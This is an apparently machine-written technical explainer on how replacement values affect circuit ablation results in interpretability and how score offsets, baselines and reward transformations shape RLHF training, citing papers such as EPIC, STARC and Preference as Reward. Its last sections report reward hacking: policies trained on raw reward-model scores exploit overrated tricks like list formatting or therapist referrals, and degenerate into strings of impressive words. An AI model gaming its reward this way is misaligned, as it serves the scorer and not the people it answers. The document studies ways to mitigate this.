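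A circuit can also fail completely when the replacement value changes. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains language models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, then tests the circuits using activations from altered prompts as replacement values. When it used mean activations instead, circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 on two models but 0.92 on a third. The paper suggests that sensitivity to the replacement value grows with the number of ablated edges, which is especially a problem for small circuits.

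In work on weight-sparse transformers, researchers found that using activations from altered prompts as replacement values made high scores much easier to reach, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying, so they used mean activations instead. With activations from an altered prompt, components outside the circuit can still pass information that the two prompts share to the output.

High scores under zero ablation can be misleading too. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, tested zeros in place of its usual mean values. With zeros, the attention heads chosen by a comparison method had the highest faithfulness in several languages on one Llama model, yet removing them did much less damage than removing the paper's own circuit. Setting the other heads to zero may have raised the comparison method's scores by removing some heads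 that interfered with the task.

### Findings that hold

Li and Subramani asked how consistent a circuit is across prompts and how specific it is to one task. They studied six tasks in five models. For each prompt, they kept the 10% of components with the highest attributions, and they defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the prompts.

Circuits made of heads and feed-forward blocks were consistent. In the median case, 88.6% of a prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, compared with only 3.9% for circuits made of individual neurons. Switching from zero to mean ablation can't affect these figures, because this step involves no ablation. It could affect specificity, which is how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's circuit is:

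| Circuit made of | Gap with zeros | Gap with means | Correlation of accuracy losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 0.7 points | 1.6 points | 0.97 |
| Neurons | 29.4 points | 36.1 points | 0.86 |

With either replacement value, the neurons are much more specific to a task than the larger components, which are hardly specific at all. The pattern may hold for both values partly because the gap compares two ablations of the same kind, so some of the damage common to both cancels. The cancellation isn't exact, as the change from 29.4 to 36.1 shows.

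The circuits were less robust than these conclusions. A second attribution method, which used the same altered prompts, also found consistent circuits of heads and blocks, but they mostly differed from the first method's. For the same task, the overlap between the two methods' circuits was 0.23, where 1 means identical. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, with an average of 0.56.

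Accounting for other ablated heads can matter more than the choice of replacement value. In the indirect-object task, some backup heads take over only when the main heads fail, so ablating one backup head alone has little effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify these heads using zero, mean, resampling and Gaussian-noise ablation. Rankings based on ablating one head at a time scored 0.603 to 0.753, where guessing scores 0.5. The paper's conditional ranking, which accounts for other ablated heads, scored 0.941 to 0.974.

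### Size-matched controls

Removing any large part of a network does some damage, so a circuit should be compared with other parts of the same size. Li and Subramani used random sets with the same number of heads and blocks from outside the circuit. *Circuit Condensation* did the same with edges. On the indirect-object task, removing its circuits cut median accuracy to 0.52, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 0.98.

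Equal numbers don't guarantee equal disturbance, because some components write much larger activations than others. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, match the disturbance itself. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence. For each block:

1. Subtract its activation from its mean, to find the change that mean ablation makes.
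2. Shuffle the numbers in this change, which keeps its overall size but breaks its connection with what the block computed.
3. Add the shuffled change at the same place, and compare the loss of accuracy with that from the real ablation.

On 50,000 photographs, ablating a single block in the smallest model lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled changes used as controls lowered it by almost the same amount, with a 90% interval for the average difference of −0.044 to +0.016 points. Most of the damage therefore came from the size and location of the disturbance rather than the loss of what the block had computed. The test can detect lost content, because in two classifiers without Mamba blocks, some real ablations lowered accuracy more than their controls did, by up to 4.2 points in one and 1.0 in the other.

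Kousar and Zia also tried resampling, which ranked the blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did, with a correlation of 0.96. The controls suggest that both methods mainly measure how fragile the network is at each place, rather than what the blocks contribute. Resampling did more damage, as expected, because it disturbs the activations more. The difference between two independent activations has twice the variance of one activation's difference from the mean, so the typical disturbance is about √2 times as large. This may also help explain why resampling gave the indirect-object circuit lower scores than means did.

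Shuffling can put large values where the network normally has small ones. In the first layer of one comparison model, the shuffled change lowered performance by 10.1 points, while the real ablation lowered it by only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore repeated the MambaVision test by randomly flipping signs instead, which keeps each value's magnitude in place, and got nearly the same average result.

Removing all six attention blocks together reduced performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffled changes of the same size, arranged to add up across blocks as the real ones do, reduced it by only 7.8 points. The blocks' computations therefore mattered a great deal, but ablating the blocks one at a time had not shown this. A circuit search that removes edges one by one could underestimate their importance in the same way, though a later test of the whole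 circuit might reveal the error.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues show that a model doesn't necessarily have two mechanisms when two replacement values lead to different circuits. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C again, and must continue with D. They varied only how common the words were, and ran ACDC with resampling on five Pythia models, three times for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control.

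The 75 circuits differed between word-frequency bands, and circuits for rarer words tended to be larger. The replacement activations also changed with the band, because the altered prompts used words from the same band. But edges found in only one band also helped in the others, and the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits. The model seems to have many interchangeable routes, and small differences between prompts determine which ones the search keeps.

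Scoring could hide this. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, not just the edges that the search selected. Doing so raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. But in Miller and colleagues' test of the indirect-object circuit, switching from nodes to edges raised the score, so no simple correction converts between node and edge scores.

Bayat Makou and colleagues did not compare replacement values, but their test could do so by scoring the circuit found with one replacement value using another. The Tracr circuit found with resampling would fail under zero ablation because it lacks the edge that carries position. Here the two circuits have to compute different things.

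### A model, a task and a contrast

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't define a best circuit. In the indirect-object task, the model has to predict that the next word is a name, and then which name. They recommend zero ablation for finding a circuit that includes both steps. If activations are instead replaced with their means over prompts about other people, the signal that a name comes next remains outside the circuit, so the circuit only has to select the name.

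Li and Subramani's altered prompts for this task swap the roles of the two names, so the original and altered prompts contain the same people and differ only in who gives and who receives. A component that detects which names are present, regardless of role, could therefore be missing from this circuit even if it is essential to the model.

A complete claim about a circuit therefore states which edges reproduce the model's behaviour, on which prompts, and what values everything else takes. A claim that omits those values, such as the claim that the Tracr model needs its position edge, can be true for some values and false for others.

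Some contrasts are more informative than others, even when they are stated. A search that replaces outputs with zeros may keep a head because the head helps the model recognise that a name comes next, or only because later layers malfunction without its usual constant output. The score is the same in both cases. One way to investigate is to keep the circuit fixed and vary the replacement value, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does for sets of attention heads. If zeros cause a large loss and the head's mean restores the behaviour, the task depends on the head's constant output but not on its response to the particular prompt.

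## The free offset in reward scores and when it cancels

A different replacement value can change which circuit a search finds. In a reward model, however, developers can often move the reference point without changing anything, because preference data do not determine where zero is and the usual training methods do not depend on it.

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians first used to rate sports teams from the results of their matches. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, it gives the probability that a judge prefers y₁ as

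P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Now add C(x), a number that may depend on the prompt but not on the response. The difference becomes

[r(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + C(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences between them or the training loss. Suppose the responses to prompt A score 1 and 2, and the responses to prompt B score 11 and 12. The model predicts a 73% preference for the higher-scoring response in both cases, because the scores differ by 1 in each pair.

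This freedom doesn't depend on the curve σ. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula by assuming that each response has a fixed utility, that each judge adds a personal bias to it, and that the judge picks the response with the higher total. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model, and if they follow a Gaussian distribution, it is an older model with a slightly different curve. In both models the probability depends only on the difference in utility, so C(x) is free.

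### Conventions for zero

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained the reward model on every pair in each ranking. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so they set the zero by convention, choosing a constant that made the contractors' own written answers, called demonstrations, score zero on average.

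This convention applies the same offset to all prompts, so it doesn't change the differences between them. The demonstration for one prompt could score 5 and the demonstration for another −5, so a response that scores 2 may be worse than the demonstration for its own prompt.

Some training libraries offer a centring penalty instead, which adds a small multiple of (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂))² to the loss for each pair. If a score difference of 1 fits the data best, the scores 11 and 12 fit as well as −0.5 and 0.5, but their squared sum is 529 rather than zero. With one pair per prompt, the penalty moves the midpoint of the two scores to zero without changing their difference. With more responses per prompt, it can distort the scores slightly. For example, the scores −1, 0 and 1 already average zero, but their pairs sum to −1, 0 and 1, so training can still lower the penalty by shrinking the differences.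 A score of zero marks only the middle of the responses the judges compared, all of which may be bad.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Researchers call the language model in training the policy and write π(y|x) for its probability of answering prompt x with response y. A policy that only maximises the score may find odd responses that the reward model wrongly rates highly. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the model they started from, π₀. For each prompt, the objective is

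E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π₀), where KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

and training maximises its average over prompts. The penalty is zero when both models give every response the same probability. It grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that π₀ rarely gives, and β sets how much this costs. Ouyang and colleagues used such a penalty for InstructGPT.

The offset has no effect on which policy is best:

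1. Replace r(x, y) with r(x, y) + C(x).
2. The policy's probabilities for a prompt sum to 1, and C(x) is the same for every response. The expected score therefore rises by exactly C(x), whatever the policy.
3. The KL term does not contain r, so it stays the same.
4. The whole objective rises by the average of C(x) over prompts. Every policy gains this amount, so the best one is still the best.

The formula for the best policy, which Wang and colleagues use, leads to the same conclusion:

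π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding C(x) multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(C(x)/β), which cancels. If π₀ gives each response to prompt A a probability of 50% and β is 1, the best policy gives the better one e² / (e¹ + e²) = 73%. For prompt B the figure is e¹² / (e¹¹ + e¹²), which is also 73%.

The proof assumes that the policy can't influence how often it receives the offset. InstructGPT's training met this condition, because each episode had one random prompt, one response and one score. A chatbot that receives a score after every reply may be able to prolong the conversation. Adding 10 to every score would then reward it for each extra reply, and subtracting 10 would reward it for ending the conversation early.

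### The expected gradient

Training approaches the best policy in small steps. At each step the policy samples a response, and the update changes that response's probability in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward R minus a baseline b. The baseline here is a number, the reward that counts as neither good nor bad. The reward's contribution to the average update is

E[ (R − b) × ∇ log π(y|x) ],

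where ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make response y more likely. Subtracting b leaves this average unchanged as long as b does not depend on the sampled response:

1. The part of the average that involves b is −b × Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x).
2. Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, the sum equals Σ ∇π(y|x), which is the gradient of Σ π(y|x).
3. The probabilities always sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

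Adding C(x) to the reward is the same as subtracting a baseline of −C(x). The baseline may depend on the prompt, so this proof also covers C(x).

The average update is the same for every such baseline, but individual updates can vary widely. Suppose the policy gives each of the two responses to a prompt a probability of 50%, and one parameter per prompt controls the odds of the better response. The update to this parameter is half the advantage after sampling the better response, and minus half the advantage after sampling the worse one. The overall mean of the four scores is 6.5. The worse response comes first in each pair in the table.

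| Baseline | Advantages on A | Updates on A | Advantages on B | Updates on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2 | −0.5, 1 | 11, 12 | −5.5, 6 |
| Overall mean | −5.5, −4.5 | 2.75, −2.25 | 4.5, 5.5 | −2.25, 2.75 |
| Each prompt's mean | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Every pair of updates averages 0.25. But with the overall mean as the baseline, both responses to prompt A have negative advantages, so whichever one the policy samples becomes less likely. Sampling the better response gives an update of −2.25, which has the wrong sign and is nine times the size of the average. Over many samples, the updates from the worse response outweigh these because it is pushed down more. Each update differs from the average by 2.5, so the policy needs about 100 samples to reduce the typical error to 0.25, the size of the average. With each prompt's own mean as the baseline, every sample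 gives an update of 0.25.

For prompt A, subtracting the overall mean is worse than subtracting nothing, because each update is off by only 0.75 without a baseline. The prompt's own mean isn't always the best choice either. If the policy chooses the better response to A 90% of the time, the mean reward is 1.9, but the baseline that removes all the noise is 1.1.

### Baselines from a group of responses

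The mean reward for a prompt is unknown, so training has to estimate it. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes two estimates that use a group of K responses to the same prompt. The training method GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the whole group from each response's reward. Its original form also divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales the advantages without moving their zero point. Another method, RLOO, subtracts the leave-one-out mean, the average reward of the other K − 1 responses.

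The group mean includes the response's own reward, so it breaks the condition that the baseline must not depend on the sampled response. The consequence is simple to work out. If b is the leave-one-out mean, the group mean is (R + (K − 1)b) / K, and so

R − group mean = ((K − 1) / K) × (R − b).

Suppose one response out of four is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The leave-one-out advantages are 1 for the correct response and −⅓ for each of the others. The group-mean advantages are 0.75 and −0.25, three quarters as large. Using the group mean therefore makes the average update a quarter smaller but doesn't change its direction.

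Venkatraman and colleagues consider this bias fairly harmless, and a higher learning rate can make up for it. But if the KL penalty is a separate term in the update, it does not shrink with the advantages. With two responses per group, subtracting the group mean halves the reward's part of the update, which changes the balance between reward and penalty as much as doubling β would. With 16 responses, the effect is like raising β by less than 7%.

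Both estimates remove C(x) from every advantage, because the response's reward and the baseline contain the same C(x). An offset of 10 on prompt B therefore adds no noise.

An alternative is a value function, a network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the part of the response written so far. This gives each token (a word or piece of a word) its own baseline, and training doesn't have to wait for the slowest response in a group. A value function may also use information that the policy doesn't have, such as the correct answer or the rewards of other responses. It can't use the rest of the same response, because that depends on the token being evaluated.

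Venkatraman and colleagues tested such value functions on a language model with 4 billion parameters. Those with extra information reached the highest reward in all four experiments, which covered reasoning puzzles, predicting what programs do, and Sudoku. The gain over an ordinary value function was largest on Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn and the value function had the solved grid. The extra information leaves the average update unchanged, so the gain came from less noise in the updates. The team repeated each experiment only two or three times, but the results suggest that a baseline can affect training a lot even when it cancels on average.

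### Constant baselines

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaced GRPO's group mean with a constant baseline. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. With a baseline of 0, correct answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong answers have none, so training only reinforces correct answers. Raising the baseline to 1 shifts these advantages to 0 and −1, so training only discourages wrong answers. The proof implies that the average update is the same for both baselines.

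The results agreed with the proof. With either 8 or 1,024 training problems, both constants led to about the same single-attempt accuracy on science questions as the group mean did.

Zhu and colleagues had earlier found an advantage in learning from failures alone. Rahman and colleagues point out that this advantage appeared in mathematics, and mainly in the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. They also suggest that software details may contribute, such as clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy.

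The noise could also explain the disagreement. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, and the policy gives each a probability of 50%. With a baseline of 1, both advantages are zero and the probabilities stay the same. With a baseline of 0, whichever solution the policy samples becomes more likely. The average change is still zero, but over many steps the probabilities drift randomly, and one solution can largely replace the other. Single-attempt accuracy would not fall, but the policy would lose some of the variety that helps when it has several attempts. Rahman and colleagues leave a full analysis to future work.

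Their experiment is also a mild test of the proof, because with rewards of 0 and 1, neither constant can be more than 1 away from the group mean. A learned reward model can have much larger offsets, and a constant baseline would then add much more noise.

### Where the offset matters

Both proofs compare responses to the same prompt and use untransformed scores. Many practical rules do neither, and the table shows three of them applied to the earlier scores.

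| Rule | Prompt A (scores 1 and 2) | Prompt B (scores 11 and 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only responses that score above 5 | keeps neither | keeps both |
| Give any response in the wrong format a score of 5 | wrong format beats both responses | wrong format loses to both |
| Cap scores at 10 | no change | both score 10, so the difference disappears |

A threshold is safe within one prompt, for example when keeping the better of two responses. A fixed penalty is safe if the developer subtracts it from the learned score, but it causes problems if it replaces that score with a fixed number. Taking 3 points off for the wrong format has the same effect on both prompts, because the penalised score still contains C(x).

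If two models answer the same prompts, C(x) adds the same amount to both average scores and cancels from the comparison, but it may not cancel if they answer different prompts. A model that answers only prompt A and always gives the better response averages 2, while a model that answers only prompt B and always gives the worse response averages 11. The same problem arises when the mix of prompts changes over time. A model that always gives the better response averages 2 on a test of prompts like A, and 7 once half of the prompts are like B, even though it has not improved.

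Capping and the log-sigmoid rewards that Wang and colleagues propose are both non-linear transformations. Under a KL penalty, such a transformation can change which policy is best even if it preserves the ranking of responses, because the best policy depends on how far apart the scores are as well as their order. Sun and colleagues argue that these transformations should be harmless, since a reward model only has to rank responses correctly and any increasing transformation preserves the ranking. Their argument holds when a developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

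### Comparisons across prompts

The offset is free only because judges compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose a judge compares response y₁ to prompt x₁ with response y₂ to a different prompt x₂. The Bradley-Terry probability is then σ( r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂) ), and adding C(x) changes the difference by C(x₁) − C(x₂). The offsets no longer cancel, so the data can show that an offset is wrong.

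For example, the scores above predict that judges will almost always prefer the worse response to prompt B (score 11) over the better response to prompt A (score 2). If judges are in fact evenly split, the two scores should be equal, so B's scores have to fall by 9, from 11 and 12 to 2 and 3. A chain of such comparisons that links all the prompts fixes every offset relative to the others. One constant remains free, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change any predicted preference.

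Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on enough comparisons recovers the true rewards up to one additive constant, under assumptions about the smoothness of the rewards and the size of the network. They allow comparisons across prompts. With only same-prompt comparisons, each prompt still has its own free constant.

Another reason they recommend cross-prompt comparisons is that the labels should be more accurate. Judges make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality, and responses to different prompts tend to differ more. In their model with Gaussian utilities, judges label about 67% of pairs correctly at one variance and 78% when the variance is four times as large.

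This benefit may be smaller than it seems. Some of the extra difference comes from prompts whose responses are better on average, and that part of the score cancels in training. A judge could correctly prefer every response to an easy question over every response to a hard one, and the labels would not show which answer to the hard question is better. The argument also assumes that judges can compare, say, a poem with tax advice on a single scale, and that their errors depend only on the difference in utility.

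### A standard form for reward functions

The free offset also makes it hard to measure how much two reward functions differ. One set of scores may be 10 higher than another everywhere and still train the same policy. Training a policy on each reward function and comparing the results takes a lot of compute and can be misleading. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the example of a user who ranks three outcomes A, B, C and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on either ranking chooses A, so the error stays hidden until A becomes unavailable.

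They work with tasks that take many steps, such as moving through a maze. The reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, with γ below 1. The offset has a more general form, called potential shaping. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ can assign any number to each state. Over an endless task, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. No policy can change where it starts, so the best policy is unaffected. This sum corresponds to C(x), with the starting state in place of the prompt.

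Gleave and colleagues' method, EPIC, first rewrites each reward function in a standard form that removes the shaping:

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ].

The capital letters are independent random draws, with S and S′ from a chosen distribution of states and A from a chosen distribution of actions. To check that the shaping disappears, let m be the average of Φ over the chosen states. The shaping contributes these amounts to the four terms:

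- first term: γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- second term: γ²m − γΦ(s′)
- third term: −γm + Φ(s)
- fourth term: −γ²m + γm

They sum to zero. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a set of transitions (steps from one state to another) and reports the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 when the two forms are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change the distance, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

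In a small grid maze, EPIC gave a distance of 0 to two reward functions that looked different but were equivalent. Another pair had the same best policy when every move succeeded, but different best policies when the agent might slip off a cliff. EPIC gave this pair a distance of 0.27, although policies trained without slipping would have looked the same.

### The choice of distribution in EPIC

With only one state, EPIC's standard form reduces to R(a) − E[R(A)], the reward minus its average over a chosen distribution of actions. Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 2 and 10. If the distribution covers only the first two equally, the standard form is −0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. If it covers all three equally, the standard form is about −3.3, −2.3 and 5.7. Both versions remove the offset but give different values, so EPIC has to use the same distribution for both reward functions it compares.

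In tasks with many states, the choice of distribution can also change the distance between reward functions that are not equivalent. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze where an agent must go round a wall to reach a goal. For reward functions learned by four methods, the distance from the true reward changed by less than a factor of two across three distributions, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

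They then designed a reward function called Mirage to defeat the test. It matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward function learned by regression. The columns give the distance from the true reward when the transitions come from an agent that moves at random, an expert, or a mixture of the two. In the last column, a higher number is better.

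| Reward function | Random | Expert | Mixture | True reward earned after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On transitions from the random or the expert agent, Mirage seems closer to the true reward than the learned function does, because these agents hardly ever visit the state where Mirage differs from the true reward. But a policy trained on Mirage performs terribly. Gleave and colleagues recommend a distribution that covers plausible transitions broadly, which is sensible but requires some idea in advance of where a trained policy might go.

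Broad coverage is a drawback when the reward function is learned. EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so its averages include impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward function has no training data for such events, so its output for them may be arbitrary. Marginal Shapley values have the same weakness, since they also combine values that never occur together. The paper's alternative, DARD, draws the next state from a model of how the environment behaves, which keeps the transitions close to realistic ones. The standard form then depends on that environment, whereas EPIC is meant to hold even if the environment changes.

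Missing data can also keep the shaping from cancelling. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a grid of 100 cells with at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, where an agent that can only step to a neighbouring cell experiences fewer than 400 of them. If S and S′ come from different distributions, the shaping no longer cancels completely and leaves γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)]. This remainder would not affect the distance if it were the same for every transition, because correlation ignores added constants. With sparse data, however, the average for each state covers only the next states recorded from it, so the remainder varies from state to state and can distort the distance.

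### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) generalises EPIC to a family of methods that put each reward function in a standard form, divide it by a measure of its size, and compute the distance between the results. Gleave is a co-author.

STARC's standard form removes one more difference that can't affect behaviour. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. One reward function gives 2 in the first state and 0 in the second, and another gives 1 in both. The action's expected reward is 1 under either function, so switching between them doesn't change any policy's expected return. EPIC can still assign them a positive distance.

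The main example of a standard form in STARC is

E[ R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) ] − V(s),

where the average is over the next states S′ that action a can lead to, and V(s) is the total reward that some fixed policy would expect to earn from state s onwards. This is an advantage, since it measures how much better action a is than what the fixed policy would do on average. The fixed policy is therefore the baseline, and Skalse and colleagues allow any policy in this role.

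STARC distances allow a choice of baseline because their guarantees hold for every choice. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward function instead of the other, relative to the range of rewards available. Any two distances with these properties agree up to constant factors, so the choice of baseline can change the size of a positive distance but can't make a distance of zero positive.

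Constant factors can still matter in practice. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, using a policy that acts at random as the baseline. The STARC distance correlated with the actual loss at 0.856, EPIC at 0.778 and DARD at 0.782. Changing how STARC measures size and distance raised its correlation to 0.873, but one such change to EPIC lowered its correlation to 0.052.

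These guarantees apply to exact calculations in environments with finitely many states and actions. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. A reward function that differed from the true one only by shaping should have been at distance 0, but the estimate was about 0.9, compared with 1.7 for the opposite of the true reward. They think the cause is sampling noise, which always adds to the estimate, and note that the estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly. Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that estimating V can take about as much computation as training a policy, which comparing reward functions directly was supposed to avoid.

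## Reference responses and scaling that change the trained policy

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect on the trained policy if training uses the raw scores, but it can change the policy if the developer transforms the scores first. In the earlier example, the responses to prompt A score 1 and 2, and those to prompt B score 11 and 12. The preference data look the same for both prompts, and with raw scores the best policy gives the better response 73% of the time on each. If the developer replaces each score r with log σ(r), the best policy gives the better response 55% of the time on prompt A and 50% on prompt B, so it learns something on A and almost nothing on B.

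Log σ(r) rises almost one for one with r when r is far below zero and hardly at all when r is far above it, so adding an offset to the scores changes how much a one-point lead raises log σ(r). A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so an offset doesn't change the effect of that lead.

### From a goal to a formula

Wang and colleagues derive a transformation that keeps this curve but fixes the zero point. They call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response. They want a policy that answers as the starting model would if all its responses that are not good were discarded.

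1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of response y, given that it is good, is proportional to π₀(y|x) × P(y is good).
2. Under a KL penalty, the best policy for a reward u is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(u(x, y)/β).
3. If β is 1, the two expressions match when u(x, y) = log P(y is good).
4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, P(y is good) = σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref(x) is the score of the reference response.

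The reward is therefore

u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) ).

For other values of β, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y|x) × P(y is good)^(1/β), so a smaller β gives more weight to responses that are more likely to be good. The offset C(x) is part of both r and r_ref, so the subtraction removes it before the curve is applied.

This log-sigmoid-centred reward increases much less than the raw score when an already good response improves. Suppose a judge would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores differ by log(999) − log(99), or about 2.3, so with β at 1 the best policy multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about 10. With the transformed reward, it multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues think a person would see little difference between two such responses if the reference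 is already good, and they doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell them apart. If it can't, training on raw scores would shift a lot of probability in response to noise.

The derivation shows how to use any reference response, but a developer still has to decide what counts as good.

### A refusal and the 85th percentile

For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference, since a refusal is harmless enough. A refusal would be a poor reference for helpfulness, because almost any attempt at an answer is more helpful. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores, which no actual response needs to match.

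They advise choosing a reference level that represents a good response, is within the policy's reach, and is still in the range where the reward model is reliable. If the reference is too low, the reward flattens out while the responses are still poor. If it is too high, every response is on the straight part of the curve and the transformation has no effect.

"Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models" trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with several strengths of KL penalty. At every distance from the starting model, policies trained on the transformed reward won more often than those trained on the raw reward, according to two separate judges. They also relied less on tricks that the reward model overrated, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to see a therapist or lawyer.

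One of the two tests is weaker evidence because it used the same reference as training. For helpfulness, a response counted as a win if a second reward model scored it above the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses, which is also the level that the transformed reward trains the policy to reach. Wang and colleagues say that other percentiles gave consistent results. The other test did not use the training reference. In that test, a larger PaLM 2 model compared responses with random ones from the starting model.

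The reference also matters when a developer combines two rewards. If a judge's verdicts on a response's helpfulness and harmlessness are independent, the probability that the response is good in both respects is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the two transformed rewards, so adding them favours responses that are good in both respects. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats each reference 90% of the time with one that beats them 45% and 99% of the time. The sums of raw scores are equal, so training on them would treat the two responses alike. The transformed rewards favour the first response, which is about 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects (0.81 against 0.4455).

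In this sum, the references act as weights. Lowering the reference for harmlessness makes that reward level off sooner, so training focuses on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile in one experiment for this reason. They say their choices are probably not the best possible.

### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. Their reward, Preference as Reward (PAR), is the probability that the policy's response beats a reference response, averaged over M references:

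reward = (1/M) × [ σ(r − r_ref,1) + … + σ(r − r_ref,M) ].

The references are ordinary samples from the starting model. The policy begins as a copy of that model, so r − r_ref starts near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

The three rewards differ in how much they pay for a one-point improvement in the score:

| Score relative to the reference | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
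| From −5 to −4 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| From 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| From 5 to 6 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Both curves remove most of the incentive to go from 5 to 6. They differ below the reference, where improving a very bad response raises the log-sigmoid reward by nearly as much as the untransformed reward but barely changes the sigmoid reward. The sigmoid also keeps the reward between 0 and 1, whereas the log-sigmoid has an upper limit of 0 and no lower limit.

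Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other rewards by training Gemma2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on the UltraFeedback preference data. They used PPO, a standard method that learns a value function for its baselines. After one pass through the data, another language model judged the policy's answers against the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates below are corrected for length because judges tend to favour long answers. MT-Bench is a second benchmark, scored out of 10.

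| Reward | Limits on the reward | Reference for each prompt | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | 0 to 1 | yes | 70.8 | 5.06 |
| Min-max scaling | 0 to 1 | no | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid centring | upper limit only | yes | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Raw score | none | no | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Mean-and-deviation scaling | none | no | 0.03 | 1.51 |
| Clipping near the running mean | move with the mean | no | 0.0 | 1.26 |
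| (Starting model) | | | 50.0 | 4.56 |

A win rate near zero means that training ruined the model. With the raw score, the reward kept rising while the answers turned into long strings of impressive words. Mean-and-deviation scaling, which subtracts the running average of all rewards and divides by their running standard deviation, did no better.

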